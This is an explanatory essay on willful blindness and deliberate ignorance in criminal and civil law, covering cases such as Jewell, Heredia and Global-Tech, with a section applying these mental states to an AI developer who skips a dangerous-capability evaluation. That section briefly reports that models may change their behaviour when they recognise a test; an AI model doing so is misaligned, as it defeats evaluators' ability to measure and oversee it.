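# Willful blindness and deliberate ignorance as failed excuses, from criminal law to AI development

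## What the law means by knowing, suspecting and having reason to know

"I did not know" is one of the most common answers to an accusation, and often it is a good one. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and that many US states have drawn on, makes ignorance of a fact a defense whenever it rules out the state of mind that the crime requires. Someone who drives a stolen painting across town, believing that it belongs to a friend, has not knowingly transported stolen goods. (Ignorance of the law itself is a different matter, and under the Code it seldom helps.)

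The defense also gives people a reason to stay ignorant. Suppose a company would be liable for selling a product that it knows to be dangerous. It can sell the product and still claim the defense if it never investigates, but if it investigates and finds a danger, it has to give up the sale or lose the defense. Lawyers call it willful blindness, or deliberate ignorance, when a person believes that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it.

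In 1882 a federal judge in New Jersey warned a jury that nobody is free to "close his eyes, when he pleases" to every source of information and then plead ignorance. The U.S. Supreme Court recalled that warning in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case in which a manufacturer had copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling the lawyer about the copying. The justices could think of no motive for that silence except "plausible deniability".

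Such cases are awkward because the excuse "I didn't know" may be literally true. How much that matters depends on the kind of law involved and the state of mind it requires.

### Crimes, torts and civil statutes

To convict someone of a crime, the prosecution must prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, which usually includes proving something about the defendant's state of mind. Under the *Model Penal Code*, if a statute does not name the mental state for a crime, the prosecution must show at least that the defendant consciously ran a risk, not just that the defendant was careless.

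A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue, usually for money. Most accident cases are claims of negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. The Montana Supreme Court listed the usual four elements in *Knapton ex rel. E.K. v. Monk* (2015): the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused an injury, and the injury led to damages. Knowledge is not a separate element, but it can bear on the duty, as it did in that case.

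Some civil statutes require knowledge. The False Claims Act, a federal law against cheating the government, applies to anyone who "knowingly" submits a false claim for payment. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), private plaintiffs suing on the government's behalf accused two pharmacy chains of reporting their full retail prices to public health programs as "usual and customary" while they offered customers discounts. The chains argued that the phrase was ambiguous and that a reasonable company could have read it their way. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this defense because the statute's knowledge requirement depends on what the defendants themselves believed when they submitted the claims. An honest mistake could still have protected the chains, but only if they had made it themselves.

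The defendant's state of mind can also affect how much they owe. Compensatory damages cover the victim's loss. If a car's brakes fail and the buyer loses $300,000 in hospital bills and wages, a careless dealer owes the same $300,000 as one who knew about the brakes. Courts can add punitive damages to punish the defendant and deter others. American courts generally reserve these for conduct worse than carelessness, such as malice or a conscious disregard for other people's safety, though the exact threshold varies by state. (English courts award them in only a few kinds of case.) So even in tort, where the victim can often win without proving knowledge, a defendant may gain a good deal from not having known.

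### The ladder of mental states

Criminal lawyers rank states of mind by how blameworthy they are. Purpose, which means wanting the harmful result, is the most blameworthy and plays little part in disputes about ignorance. The less blameworthy states are easiest to tell apart when the facts stay the same, so the four examples below involve the same dealer and the same car with failing brakes, and differ only in the dealer's state of mind.

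| Mental state | What the dealer thinks and does | What the court looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Has read the mechanic's report that the brakes are failing, and sells the car | The dealer's own awareness |
| Willful blindness | Thinks the brakes are very probably failing, and tells the mechanic to leave them out of the inspection so as not to hear it | The dealer's own belief, and the reason for avoiding the check |
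| Recklessness | Realizes there is a serious risk that the brakes are bad, and sells the car anyway | The dealer's own awareness of the risk, and whether running it was justified |
| Negligence | Never thinks about the brakes, though a careful dealer would have | What a reasonable dealer would have noticed and done |

The main divide is between the last two rows. Knowledge, willful blindness and recklessness are subjective because the court must decide what was actually in the defendant's mind. Negligence is objective because the court compares the defendant with a reasonable person, so a sincere "it never crossed my mind" is no defense.

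A conviction can depend on which of these standards the prosecution must meet, as it did in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman had sent a singer hundreds of Facebook messages, some of them frightening, and Colorado convicted him by showing that a reasonable person would have read them as threats. The Supreme Court set the judgment aside. It held that because the crime consisted of speech, the Constitution required the state to prove that Counterman had some awareness of how threatening the messages were, though recklessness was enough.

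The table makes the divide look cleaner than it is. Recklessness is partly objective, since the *Model Penal Code* requires that the defendant both be conscious of the risk and depart grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. Some areas of law use a version of recklessness that does not depend on the defendant's awareness; Midpage's summary of the *SuperValu* case (2023) cites *Farmer v. Brennan*, a 1994 Supreme Court decision, as recognizing such objective forms. For negligence, the Code requires a gross deviation from reasonable care before there is criminal liability, while in tort an ordinary lapse is enough. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, as quoted in *Contract Law and the Hand Formula*, defines negligence as a failure to exercise "reasonable care under all the circumstances".

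The hardest line to draw is between willful blindness and recklessness, because both kinds of defendant suspect something and go ahead. In *Global-Tech*, the Supreme Court required belief in a high probability plus deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth for willful blindness, and described a reckless person as one who "merely knows" of a substantial and unjustified risk. Twelve years later, in *SuperValu*, the Court used a milder description for deliberate ignorance under the False Claims Act, awareness of a substantial risk combined with an intentional failure to check. It put no percentage on either a high probability or a substantial risk. A car dealer who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the brakes are bad and refuses to let a mechanic check them seems to fit the *SuperValu* description but may well not fit the *Global-Tech* one. The difference hardly matters under the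 False Claims Act, where recklessness is enough for liability, but it matters a great deal under a law that requires nothing less than knowledge.

Under the *Model Penal Code*, proof of a more culpable mental state always satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so a defendant cannot defeat a charge of recklessness by showing that he acted knowingly. The reverse is not true. Staying ignorant therefore protects people only against laws that require a more culpable mental state than can still be proved against them. The dealer who silences the mechanic may have avoided acting "knowingly", but he can still be found negligent.

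### "Reason to know" and "should know"

Many legal rules use a standard between "knows" and "negligently", phrased as either "has reason to know" or "should know". Section 12 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts gives the standard account of the difference, which is easy to miss. A Restatement is the American Law Institute's summary of what courts have decided, not legislation. The North Dakota Supreme Court stressed this in *Barsness v. General Diesel & Equipment Co.* (1986), where it declined to "adopt" a section of the Restatement but relied on it as a respected authority.

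People have *reason to know* a fact if they already hold information from which a reasonably intelligent person would infer it, or would think it likely enough to act as if it were true. If the person is cleverer than average, the test is what someone that clever would infer. People *should know* a fact if they owe someone else a duty to make reasonable efforts to find out, and those efforts would have revealed it. Only "should know" implies a duty to investigate.

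The Montana Supreme Court decided *Knapton* on the difference between "had reason to know" and "should have known." Kimberlee Johnson rented out a house in Havre, Montana, to a couple with several dogs of pit bull ancestry. One of the dogs bit a neighbor's daughter in July 2011 and her younger sister that October. The girls' father sued Johnson over the second bite, arguing that a landlord who visited the house so often should have known that the dogs were vicious. The court said this was the wrong standard. The rule for landlords applies to those who "knew or had reason to know" of the danger, so Johnson had no duty to investigate, and the court considered only what she could have inferred from the information she had. She could have inferred very little, because there was no evidence that anyone had told her about the first bite, and in her experience the dogs were affectionate. The father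 lost without a trial. Under a "should know" rule, the court would have had to ask whether a careful landlord would have made inquiries, and asking the neighbors after July would have revealed the first bite.

Minnesota's partnership statute draws a similar line in its section titled *Knowledge and Notice*. Partners "know" only what they are actually aware of, but they have "notice" of whatever they have reason to know "from all of the facts known" to them at the time. Rules that require actual knowledge are narrower still. *The State of Lawyer Knowledge*, an article on the ethics rules for American lawyers, reports that the most accepted reason for requiring actual knowledge is to exclude any duty to inquire.

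Courts do not always keep "reason to know" separate from "should have known". In *Barsness*, a company had leased a crane to a church whose building superintendent had little experience with cranes, and a worker fell about thirty-five feet when the basket came loose. The judges quoted a rule that depends on whether the supplier "knows or has reason to know" that the user is inexperienced, but by the end of their analysis they were telling the jury to decide whether the company "knew or should have known". An older Wisconsin case, *Zdunek v. Thomas* (1934), also blurs the phrases. It repeats the general rule that a person who has facts that call for an inquiry, and does not make one, is treated as knowing whatever a proper inquiry would have shown. This is a form of constructive knowledge, which the law attributes to people whether or not they have it. The wording of a rule is therefore only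 a guide to whether someone had to inquire.

### One AI developer, three states of mind

AI developers can remain ignorant of a dangerous ability in their systems simply by not looking for it. Unlike car makers, who choose the brakes they install, they do not program the abilities of today's leading systems one at a time. These abilities emerge during training, so, as *Declare and Justify* (2024) puts it, developers do not know what their systems can do until they test them, "and sometimes not even then".

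The two main ways to examine a model are evaluation and interpretability. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might ask it for help with making a weapon, or give it a simulated office job in which lying would benefit it. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines evaluations broadly enough to include tests before and after release. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings to explain or predict its behavior. Both methods are imperfect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes capability evaluations as almost ubiquitous but very uneven in rigor, and warns that models may change their behavior when they recognize a test.

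Suppose a small company, whose founder makes every decision, has trained a language model and plans to release it in a month. The model can guide an untrained person through an attack on a hospital's computer network, and a two-week evaluation would reveal this. After the release, a stranger uses the model to carry out such an attack, and patients are harmed.

Suppose first that the founder runs the evaluation, reads that the model led a tester through a simulated attack from start to finish, and releases the model on schedule because a competitor is about to release something similar. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that competitive pressure might lead developers to release models despite risks they have discovered. The founder has actual knowledge of what the model can do, but perhaps not of the harm it will cause. Under the *Model Penal Code*, knowing that a result will follow means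 being aware that it is practically certain, and the founder may have thought an attack likely but not certain. Recklessness may therefore better describe the founder's state of mind about the patients' injuries.

In the case of the avoiding developer, an engineer mentions that an early version of the model did alarmingly well on some hacking exercises. The founder suspects that the full evaluation would go badly, and cancels it. This suggests willful blindness, but the label depends on how strong the suspicion was and why the founder cancelled. A founder who thought a bad result highly probable and did not want it on file fits the definition well. One who put the chance at one in five and wanted to save the two weeks the evaluation would take looks reckless instead.

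The unthinking developer built the model to help clinics schedule appointments, and the idea of testing it for hacking never came up. Real developers also miss risks this way. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of 35 people building AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), found that they were better at spotting risks tied to a product's intended use than broader harms further downstream. Nine of them described the field as too new to have established practices. A founder who is aware of no risk can be neither reckless, in the usual sense, nor willfully blind. The founder could still be negligent, but only if a reasonable developer would have thought to run the test. "Reason to know" does not cover this founder, who had no facts pointing to the danger, but "should know" might. The unthinking company's records may look much like those of the company that avoided testing,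 since neither has a test result, and the engineer's remark could be the only evidence that distinguishes them.

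## The criminal law view that deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge

Suppose it is a crime to sell a car while knowing that its brakes are failing. A dealer could avoid knowing for certain by telling his mechanic not to check them. Since the nineteenth century, English and American judges have mostly refused to excuse people who do this, reasoning that someone who chooses not to find out can be treated as knowing.

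Simons (2022) lists several other names for willful blindness, including willful ignorance, conscious avoidance and the "ostrich" instruction. The last is an instruction a judge gives the jury about the law, named after the bird that supposedly hides its head to avoid seeing hunters.

### From naval stores to the Model Penal Code

Wilson's *The Doctrine of Wilful Blindness* traces the idea to English forgery cases of the early nineteenth century. The better-known starting point is *R v Sleep* (1861). Sleep had naval stores that bore the Admiralty's mark, which was an offense, but the judges held that he lacked a guilty mind because he did not know about the mark.

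Sleep's ignorance was honest. In *Regina v. Prince*, an 1875 decision of the Court for Crown Cases Reserved about the abduction of a girl, Baron Bramwell, one of the judges, imagined a different case. Someone tells the man that there is a mark, and he answers that he will chance whether it is the Admiralty's. Bramwell did not state the result, but earlier in the same judgment he had said that a person who has no belief either way and goes ahead regardless has a guilty mind. Around 1860, in *R v W White*, he had also told a jury that a man could be guilty of receiving lead "knowing" it to be stolen even if he only believed it was.

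By today's standards, a man who takes his chance sounds reckless rather than willfully blind. Later English judges defined willful blindness more narrowly. Wilson quotes Lord Sumner, who in a case reported in 1921 distinguished two kinds of ignorance in people who do not want to know something. Someone who avoids a fact because it is tedious or unpleasant to learn is really ignorant. Someone else may already be convinced of the substance and avoid only the proof, because it might "embarrass his denials". Sumner called this second kind of ignorance "a mere affectation and disguise". Thirty years later Justice Devlin described willful blindness as "knowledge of the second degree" and distinguished it from merely neglecting to make inquiries, which he thought generally had no place in criminal law.

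*R. v. Marabella* (1956), a Canadian case that Wilson discusses, illustrates Sumner's second kind of ignorance. Marabella bought a large amount of stolen copper at a very low price. When he asked where it came from, the seller told him never to mind, and that if he did not want it they would take it to Hamilton. Marabella asked nothing more. The judge convicted him, finding that he had stopped asking to avoid knowledge that "would be dangerous to him".

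The 1882 American warning against closing one's eyes came from *United States v. Houghton*. In his charge to the jury, the trial judge was correcting what he called a "great misapprehension" about how far ignorance excuses. The U.S. Supreme Court later described the charge as one of the earliest American references to the doctrine.

The Supreme Court first touched on the idea in 1899, in *Spurr v. United States*. Spurr, the president of a Nashville bank, had certified four checks for a cotton firm, which meant vouching that the firm had the money to cover them. The checks came to $95,641.95, and the firm's account was overdrawn. Spurr argued that he had asked the cashier or the exchange clerk every time, and that they had assured him the money was there. The justices remarked that a jury may presume "evil design" if a bank officer "purposely keeps himself in ignorance" of whether the customer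 has the money.

Later courts have relied heavily on that sentence, perhaps too heavily. Spurr won because the trial judge had failed to explain to the jury that the crime had to be "wilful", so the remark did not decide the case. The remark also concerned inferring a wrongful intent, and it treated gross indifference to one's duty the same as deliberate ignorance, which modern courts do not.

The drafters of the *Model Penal Code* replaced such remarks with a definition. Section 2.02(7) applies when a crime requires knowledge that a particular fact exists. A person has that knowledge if he is "aware of a high probability" that the fact exists, "unless he actually believes that it does not exist". (A draft from 1955 had required only a "substantial" probability.)

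The drafters' comment presents the definition as their answer to what British writers called wilful blindness, yet the definition does not mention avoidance. A dealer who thinks the brakes are very probably failing knows it for the Code's purposes, whether or not he silenced the mechanic. The definition also covers only existing facts, such as the state of the brakes. For future results, such as whether the buyer will crash, the Code keeps its stricter test of practical certainty.

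The exception for actual belief keeps the rule subjective and protects sincere people, including naive ones. Suppose a traveler's brother asks him to carry home a suitcase that contains drugs. The traveler is aware that most people who get such a request in that town end up carrying drugs, but he is convinced that his brother would never do this to him. He did not know about the drugs in the Code's sense, even if any sensible person would have opened the suitcase.

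### United States v. Jewell

Most American legal discussion of deliberate ignorance starts from *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

Jewell testified that he had sold his car for $100 to have a good time, rented another one, and driven with a friend from Los Angeles to Mexico. In a Tijuana bar, a stranger who gave his name only as Ray offered to sell them marijuana. When they declined, Ray offered $100 for driving a car north across the border. The friend refused, later testifying, "It didn't sound right to me," but Jewell accepted. Ray told him to leave the car at the address on its registration slip with the keys in the ashtray. The person who lived at that address had sold the car a year earlier.

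Before he left, Jewell looked in the car's glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, where he noticed what he called "a void" but did not investigate it. Customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana, worth $6,250, in a secret compartment between the trunk and the rear seat. According to a federal drug agent, Jewell said he had thought there was probably something illegal in the car but, because he had found nothing, he assumed the people at the border wouldn't either.

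A jury could conclude from this evidence that Jewell planned the smuggling from the start and lied about all of it, in which case he had actual knowledge. Or it could conclude that he was telling the truth when he said he did not know about the marijuana, because he had taken care not to look in the one place where it was likely to be.

His lawyer asked the judge to tell the jury that it could convict only if Jewell knew that he had marijuana. The judge refused because that instruction suggested that "absolutely, positively, he has to know that it's there". He told the jurors that the government could meet its burden by proving, beyond a reasonable doubt, that if Jewell was not aware of the marijuana, his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth". The jury convicted Jewell, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction by nine votes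 to four. Anthony Kennedy, the future Supreme Court justice, wrote a dissent. He thought the instruction allowed a conviction without knowledge.

Judge James Browning, writing for the majority, conceded in a footnote that the trial judge should have told the jurors directly about both parts of the Code's definition, the high probability and the exception for a person who actually believes the opposite. He let the conviction stand because Jewell's lawyer had not objected on that ground and because he thought the words "solely and entirely" implied both parts. If someone honestly believed there was nothing to find, it is hard to see how his ignorance could come entirely from a wish not to know. Other courts were stricter. A year earlier, in *United States v. Bright*, the federal appeals court in New York had reversed a conviction because the trial judge refused to mention the exception.

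### Why the majority counted it as knowledge

One of Browning's two justifications rests on the ordinary meaning of "know". In ordinary speech, people can know things without being absolutely certain of them, and Browning inferred that acting "knowingly" includes acting with an awareness that the fact in question is highly probable.

This argument is more persuasive than it may look. If knowledge required certainty, hardly anyone would know what was in a sealed package, not even a smuggler who had packed a dozen like it. Judge Susan Graber, who wanted to get rid of the *Jewell* rule, gave one of the best illustrations in her dissent in a later case. She described a husband who comes home at one in the morning every Friday, will not say where he has been, and leaves shirts with lipstick stains in the laundry. His wife's friends will say that she knows he is having an affair, even if she refuses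 to seek confirmation. Graber concluded that jurors can find knowledge in such cases by common sense and do not need a special instruction, but she agreed with Browning about what it means to know something.

The other justification is that deliberate ignorance and positive knowledge are "equally culpable". Jewell and a courier who opened the compartment, saw the marijuana and drove on would both have been willing to carry drugs across the border for $100, and both would have done it. The only difference is that Jewell left himself an excuse in case the police stopped him, and it would be strange if that made him less guilty. Glanville Williams, the English scholar on whom Browning relied, thought that a willfully blind person in effect intends "to cheat the administration of justice". Philosophers and judges have since attacked the claim of equal blame, but it is most plausible for a courier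 like Jewell.

Browning also worried that if only positive knowledge counted, deliberate ignorance would be a defense. He had no doubt that drug traffickers "would make the most of it". He pointed to the many appeals that already involved people who had avoided learning what was in a car, a suitcase or a parcel under their clothes.

Browning argued against leaving juries to infer that such people knew, because many couriers can truthfully testify that they do not know what they are carrying. If the law required positive knowledge, a jury could convict a truthful courier only by wrongly disbelieving the testimony or by ignoring the law. This seems to be his hardest point to answer.

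He also had support from the Supreme Court, which had used the Code's definition of knowledge in three cases between 1969 and 1973, though none of them concerned a jury instruction. In one, the Court wrote that heroin dealers will inevitably learn that their product is smuggled unless they practice "a studied ignorance to which they are not entitled".

The two justifications do not cover quite the same people, however. The argument from the word "know" applies to anyone who is aware of a high probability, whatever their reason for not checking. The argument from blame is strongest for people who stay ignorant in order to have an excuse, and much weaker for someone who had a decent reason not to look. Both arguments applied to the defendant in *Jewell*, so the Ninth Circuit did not have to address the difference until thirty-one years later.

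### Does the reason for not looking matter?

Carmen Heredia was driving her aunt Belia's car from Nogales to Tucson with her mother, another aunt and her two children. At a Border Patrol checkpoint, an agent noticed a very strong smell of perfume. A second agent opened the trunk and found 349.2 pounds of marijuana surrounded by dryer sheets.

Heredia had smelled detergent in the car before setting off. Belia told her it was spilled fabric softener, but Heredia did not believe her. Heredia admitted at trial that she had come to suspect drugs, because her mother, who was not working, was nervous and carrying a lot of cash. But she said she became suspicious only after the last exit before the checkpoint, when it was too dangerous to pull over. The judge told the jurors they could find that she had acted knowingly if she was aware of a high probability that there were drugs in the car and "deliberately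 avoided learning the truth", and they convicted her.

On appeal, Heredia asked the court to overrule *Jewell* or, failing that, to require proof of motive. Under some earlier Ninth Circuit decisions, the defendant must have avoided the truth to have a defense if charged, and three other federal appeals courts had followed those decisions. She argued that without this requirement, the law would punish people who fail to investigate because investigating is unsafe or impractical.

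In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Heredia* (2007), the majority rejected both requests. Judge Alex Kozinski wrote that Congress had meant to punish people who "don't know because they don't want to know", and noted that every regional federal appeals court except the one in Washington, D.C., had by then adopted the central holding of *Jewell*. He thought the word "deliberately" gave defendants enough protection without a separate test of motive, since a driver who does not stop because stopping is dangerous, or who has no meaningful choice, has not deliberately avoided learning the truth. Otherwise, in his view, the reason for not looking did not affect whether the person had enough information to count as knowing.

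Judge Andrew Kleinfeld voted to uphold the conviction but disagreed strongly with the court about motive. He thought willful blindness is as bad as knowledge only because it is willful, so a jury should have to find that the defendant stayed ignorant to escape criminal responsibility. Without that requirement, he argued, the court had invented a duty to investigate other people's crimes. He gave the example of FedEx, which must realize that some of its packages contain drugs but leaves them closed to save time and money. A man who drives his mother, "a child of the sixties", to Thanksgiving might well suspect that her suitcase contains drugs and still not want to go through her clothes.

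Kozinski had a good answer about FedEx. If a tiny share of tens of thousands of packages contains drugs, there is no high probability that any particular package does, though a package leaking white powder would be different. This answer does not help the son. If he thinks it highly probable that the suitcase contains marijuana, and doesn't open it because he respects his mother, he seems to meet both of Kozinski's conditions. Nothing forced him to avoid looking, and Kozinski said expressly that an innocent motive for remaining ignorant makes no difference. A prosecutor might well use discretion and not charge him, but he would still have no legal defense.

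The disagreement goes back to the two justifications in *Jewell*. On the question of motive, Kozinski relied on the meaning of "know", while Kleinfeld relied on the view that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge. Each position has a weakness. If having enough information amounts to knowing, it is unclear why the prosecution should have to prove avoidance at all, and the *Model Penal Code* does not require this. Kleinfeld's version requires jurors to find a specific motive that a defendant has good reason to hide.

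Graber and three colleagues would have abandoned *Jewell*. They pointed out that Congress had written "knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe" into neighboring provisions of the same drug law, but not into the one Heredia violated. Kozinski replied that "reasonable cause to believe" is an objective standard that is much easier to meet than willful blindness, so its use elsewhere shows little about what "knowingly" includes.

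*Heredia* also made the instruction easier to get. Several earlier decisions had advised judges to give it only rarely, for fear that juries would convict people for carelessness. The majority overruled that advice. A trial judge must now ask whether a rational jury could reject the evidence of actual knowledge and still find willful blindness. In Heredia's case it could, because the jurors might have believed that she did not know about the marijuana, but not that she became suspicious only after the last exit. Because prosecutors cannot predict which parts of a defendant's story a jury will accept, they may ask for instructions on both theories, even though the two are inconsistent. Appeals courts will seldom second-guess the trial judge's decision.

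### What jurors hear today

The Ninth Circuit's current model instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, closely follows *Heredia* and was still on the court's website in August 2026. Under it, jurors may find that a defendant acted knowingly if the prosecution proves two things beyond a reasonable doubt.

The defendant must have been "aware of a high probability" of the fact, for instance that there were drugs in the car. A vague suspicion is not enough. Prosecutors hope for evidence like Jewell's admission that there was "probably" something illegal in the car, but more often they have to prove awareness from circumstances such as an odd payment or an unbelievable story.

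The defendant must also have "deliberately avoided learning the truth". Marabella did so when he dropped his question about the copper. Judge Kleinfeld thought the jury could find that Heredia did too, partly because she never asked her mother or her aunt whether there were drugs in the car. How far merely failing to ask meets this requirement is disputed. According to the commentary to the instruction, the government need not prove that the defendant wanted a defense against prosecution.

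The doctrine developed in cases about stolen goods and drugs, but judges now apply it much more widely. The commentary cites a case about asbestos in condominium ceilings and another about health care fraud, and Simons adds foreign bribery and failure to pay child support. Courts still often apply the doctrine to drug couriers. The Ninth Circuit (2017) upheld the conviction of Jose Nava, who had tried to bring two wheels of cheese containing hidden methamphetamine into the United States from Mexico. The trial judge had given the deliberate ignorance instruction over Nava's objection.

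One of the instruction's two closing exclusions bars jurors from finding knowledge if the defendant was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish". This is a little more protective than the version at Heredia's trial, which mentioned only carelessness, but it still does not name recklessness, which Kleinfeld had wanted included. A reckless defendant should usually escape a finding of knowledge anyway, because either the risk did not seem highly probable or the defendant did not deliberately avoid the truth. It is less certain that jurors reliably distinguish recklessness from deliberate ignorance without being told to.

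Jurors also may not find knowledge if the defendant actually believed that the fact was untrue. This exception comes from the *Model Penal Code*, and the instruction now states it to the jury. The American scholar Rollin Perkins, whom Kennedy cited in *Jewell*, complained that the Code let off too many people, such as a buyer who has been warned that goods may be stolen, forms no belief either way and deliberately avoids finding out. The exception does not protect that buyer, since he does not believe that the goods are not stolen, but he is still acquitted if he never thought theft highly probable. If Heredia had believed her aunt's story about the fabric softener, she would have been entitled to an acquittal, however foolish her belief.

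## Global-Tech v. SEB and willful blindness in civil cases

Judges developed willful blindness for criminal cases, but some civil statutes also require knowledge, which gives the people they govern the same reason to avoid learning the facts. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, the 2011 deep fryer case, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a civil patent dispute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*, the Court had never before applied it in a civil case or held that proof of willful blindness can substitute for actual knowledge. Lower courts had accepted that substitution in criminal cases since long before *Jewell*.

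### The copied fryer

In the late 1980s SEB, a French home appliance maker, invented a deep fryer whose outer surfaces stay cool during frying. A ring holds the metal pan away from the plastic housing, and the air between them insulates the housing. SEB obtained a US patent in 1991 and later sold the fryer successfully in America under its T-Fal brand.

In 1997 Sunbeam, an American competitor of SEB, asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except the cosmetic features. SEB had made that fryer for a foreign market, so it had no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to study whether it could legally sell its fryer, but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer did not find SEB's patent. In August 1997 he wrote that the fryer did not infringe any of the patents he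 had found, and Pentalpha started selling to Sunbeam that month.

Sunbeam resold the fryers under its own brand for less than SEB charged, and SEB began to lose customers. SEB sued Sunbeam in March 1998, and Sunbeam told Pentalpha about the lawsuit in April. Pentalpha still went on to supply two more American companies, Fingerhut and Montgomery Ward. After settling with Sunbeam, SEB sued Pentalpha and won a jury verdict.

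Pentalpha could hardly deny that it knew about the patent after April 1998, but SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew about it in the eight months before that.

### Why SEB had to prove knowledge

A company that sells a patented invention without permission infringes the patent even if it doesn't know the patent exists. But SEB also accused Pentalpha of inducing Sunbeam and the others to infringe by reselling the fryers in the United States. Section 271(b) of the Patent Act makes anyone who "actively induces infringement" liable, and the inducement claim was the one that reached the Supreme Court.

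The section does not mention knowledge. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for eight of the nine justices, compared its wording to a statement that a used car salesman induced a customer to buy a damaged car. That could mean that the salesman knew about the damage, or only that the car happened to be damaged. Likewise, inducing infringement could mean encouraging sales that a company knows infringe a patent, or only encouraging sales that turn out to infringe one.

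Court decisions from before the 1952 Act supported both readings. Alito settled the question with a 1964 precedent about the neighboring section 271(c), which covers companies that sell specially made components for infringing products. In that case, five justices concluded that the seller must know about the patent, and four disagreed. Alito found strong arguments for both views, but he kept the 1964 rule because Congress had left it alone for nearly half a century and SEB had not asked the Court to overrule it. He also thought it would be strange to require knowledge of the patent under one section and not the other.

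SEB therefore had to prove that Pentalpha knew the resales would infringe a patent. This requirement rests more on precedent than on any theory of blame, and Pentalpha's beliefs about the patent might not have mattered if one justice had voted differently in 1964.

### From "known risk" to "high probability"

The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that handles patent cases, had upheld the verdict on the ground that Pentalpha "deliberately disregarded a known risk" that SEB had a patent. It considered this a form of actual knowledge, but the Supreme Court disagreed.

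One problem was that a known risk can be small. A company that launches a kitchen appliance knows that somebody may hold a patent on part of it, but it would be odd to say that the company therefore knows about the patent. The other was that people can be indifferent to a risk without trying to avoid learning more about it.

Alito replaced the Federal Circuit's test with two requirements that he found in the criminal decisions of the regional appeals courts:

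1. The defendant must personally think there is a "high probability" that the fact in question is true.
2. The defendant must "take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact".

Justice Alito wrote that a person who meets both requirements "can almost be said to have actually known" the critical facts, a formula he took from Glanville Williams. To justify extending the doctrine to civil cases, he cited little beyond its long history and wide acceptance among federal judges. Justice Kennedy, who had dissented in *Jewell* as an appeals judge, dissented again because he did not accept that willful blindness is knowledge.

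The two requirements leave out the *Model Penal Code*'s exception for people who actually believe that the fact does not exist. This could matter to a manufacturer who thought it highly likely that a patent existed, avoided the best way of checking, and then sincerely came to believe there was none because of a lawyer's letter. The Code would protect that manufacturer, but a literal reading of Alito's test might not.

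### The evidence against Pentalpha

SEB had to prove from circumstantial evidence that Pentalpha's chief executive, John Sham, expected to find a patent, because nobody produced a memo in which he said so. SEB's fryer was better than its American competitors, and its sales were growing. Sham testified that Pentalpha had done market research and gathered as much information as it could. Pentalpha also copied everything but the fryer's cosmetic features, which showed that it thought the technology was valuable.

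This evidence alone would leave some doubt, since many good products have no patent. But Sham was a named inventor on numerous US patents and knew that goods made for foreign markets usually lack US patent markings, so he could not have learned much from the unmarked fryer about whether SEB had a US patent. A jury could conclude that someone with his experience thought a patent was highly probable.

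On deliberate avoidance, the Court considered it revealing that Pentalpha had copied an overseas model. This may not show much by itself, because a company in Hong Kong might buy a fryer there simply for convenience. Sham's silence toward the lawyer is much harder to explain. The name of the company he had copied from was an obvious place to start a patent search, and withholding it made the search less likely to succeed. Asked at trial whether the lawyer would have done better with this information, Sham answered only that a patent search is not an "easy job".

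Pentalpha lost under the stricter test even though no jury had applied it. The trial judge had given a "knew or should have known" instruction. Pentalpha had not challenged the instructions in the Federal Circuit, so the Supreme Court refused to send the case back for a new trial. The Court viewed the evidence in the way most favorable to SEB and asked only whether a jury could have found willful blindness.

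The case also leaves it unclear when doing nothing is enough for willful blindness. Alito required "active efforts" to avoid knowledge, yet the worst evidence against Pentalpha was Sham's silence. It looked deliberate largely because he had commissioned a legal opinion and then withheld the fact most useful for it. If Pentalpha had never hired a lawyer, SEB would have found it harder to point to a deliberate action.

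### The False Claims Act

The False Claims Act covers willful blindness explicitly, whereas courts had to read it into the Patent Act. Under the definition Congress added in 1986, people act "knowingly" if they have actual knowledge of the relevant information, or act in deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of whether it is true or false. The government does not have to prove a specific intent to defraud. The Senate committee that worked on the amendment had in mind, among others, contractors who avoid learning the facts and fail to make simple inquiries.

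Because the definition includes reckless disregard, plaintiffs rarely need to meet anything like the *Global-Tech* test. Suppose the owner of a clinic bills the federal Medicare program for blood tests by an outside laboratory. She comes to think there is a 30 percent chance that the laboratory is inventing the results, but she keeps billing. She does not believe that fraud is highly probable, and she may have taken no steps to avoid finding out. A jury could still find that she recklessly disregarded whether her claims were true. Deliberate disregard of a known risk, which was not enough under the Patent Act, would probably be enough here.

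If the owner did not suspect a problem and overlooked an odd invoice through ordinary carelessness, she would have a good defense under the Act, even if a more careful owner would have noticed it.

### Blind-eye knowledge in England

English judges often call the civil version of the doctrine "blind-eye knowledge", after Admiral Nelson, who is said to have put his telescope to his blind eye at the Battle of Copenhagen to avoid seeing a signal to withdraw. The leading case is *Manifest Shipping v Uni-Polaris* (2001), decided by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court.

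The cargo ship *Star Sea* had a disastrous fire in 1990. Her master did not know how to use the carbon dioxide system for putting out engine room fires. The insurers refused to pay, relying on the Marine Insurance Act 1906. Under the Act, an insurer does not have to cover a loss caused by unseaworthiness if the owner was "privy" to the ship's condition when sending her to sea. Being privy means knowing about the condition and going along with it. Fires on two other ships in the same group should have alerted the owners to problems with their fire precautions, and the trial judge thought they had not wanted to know.

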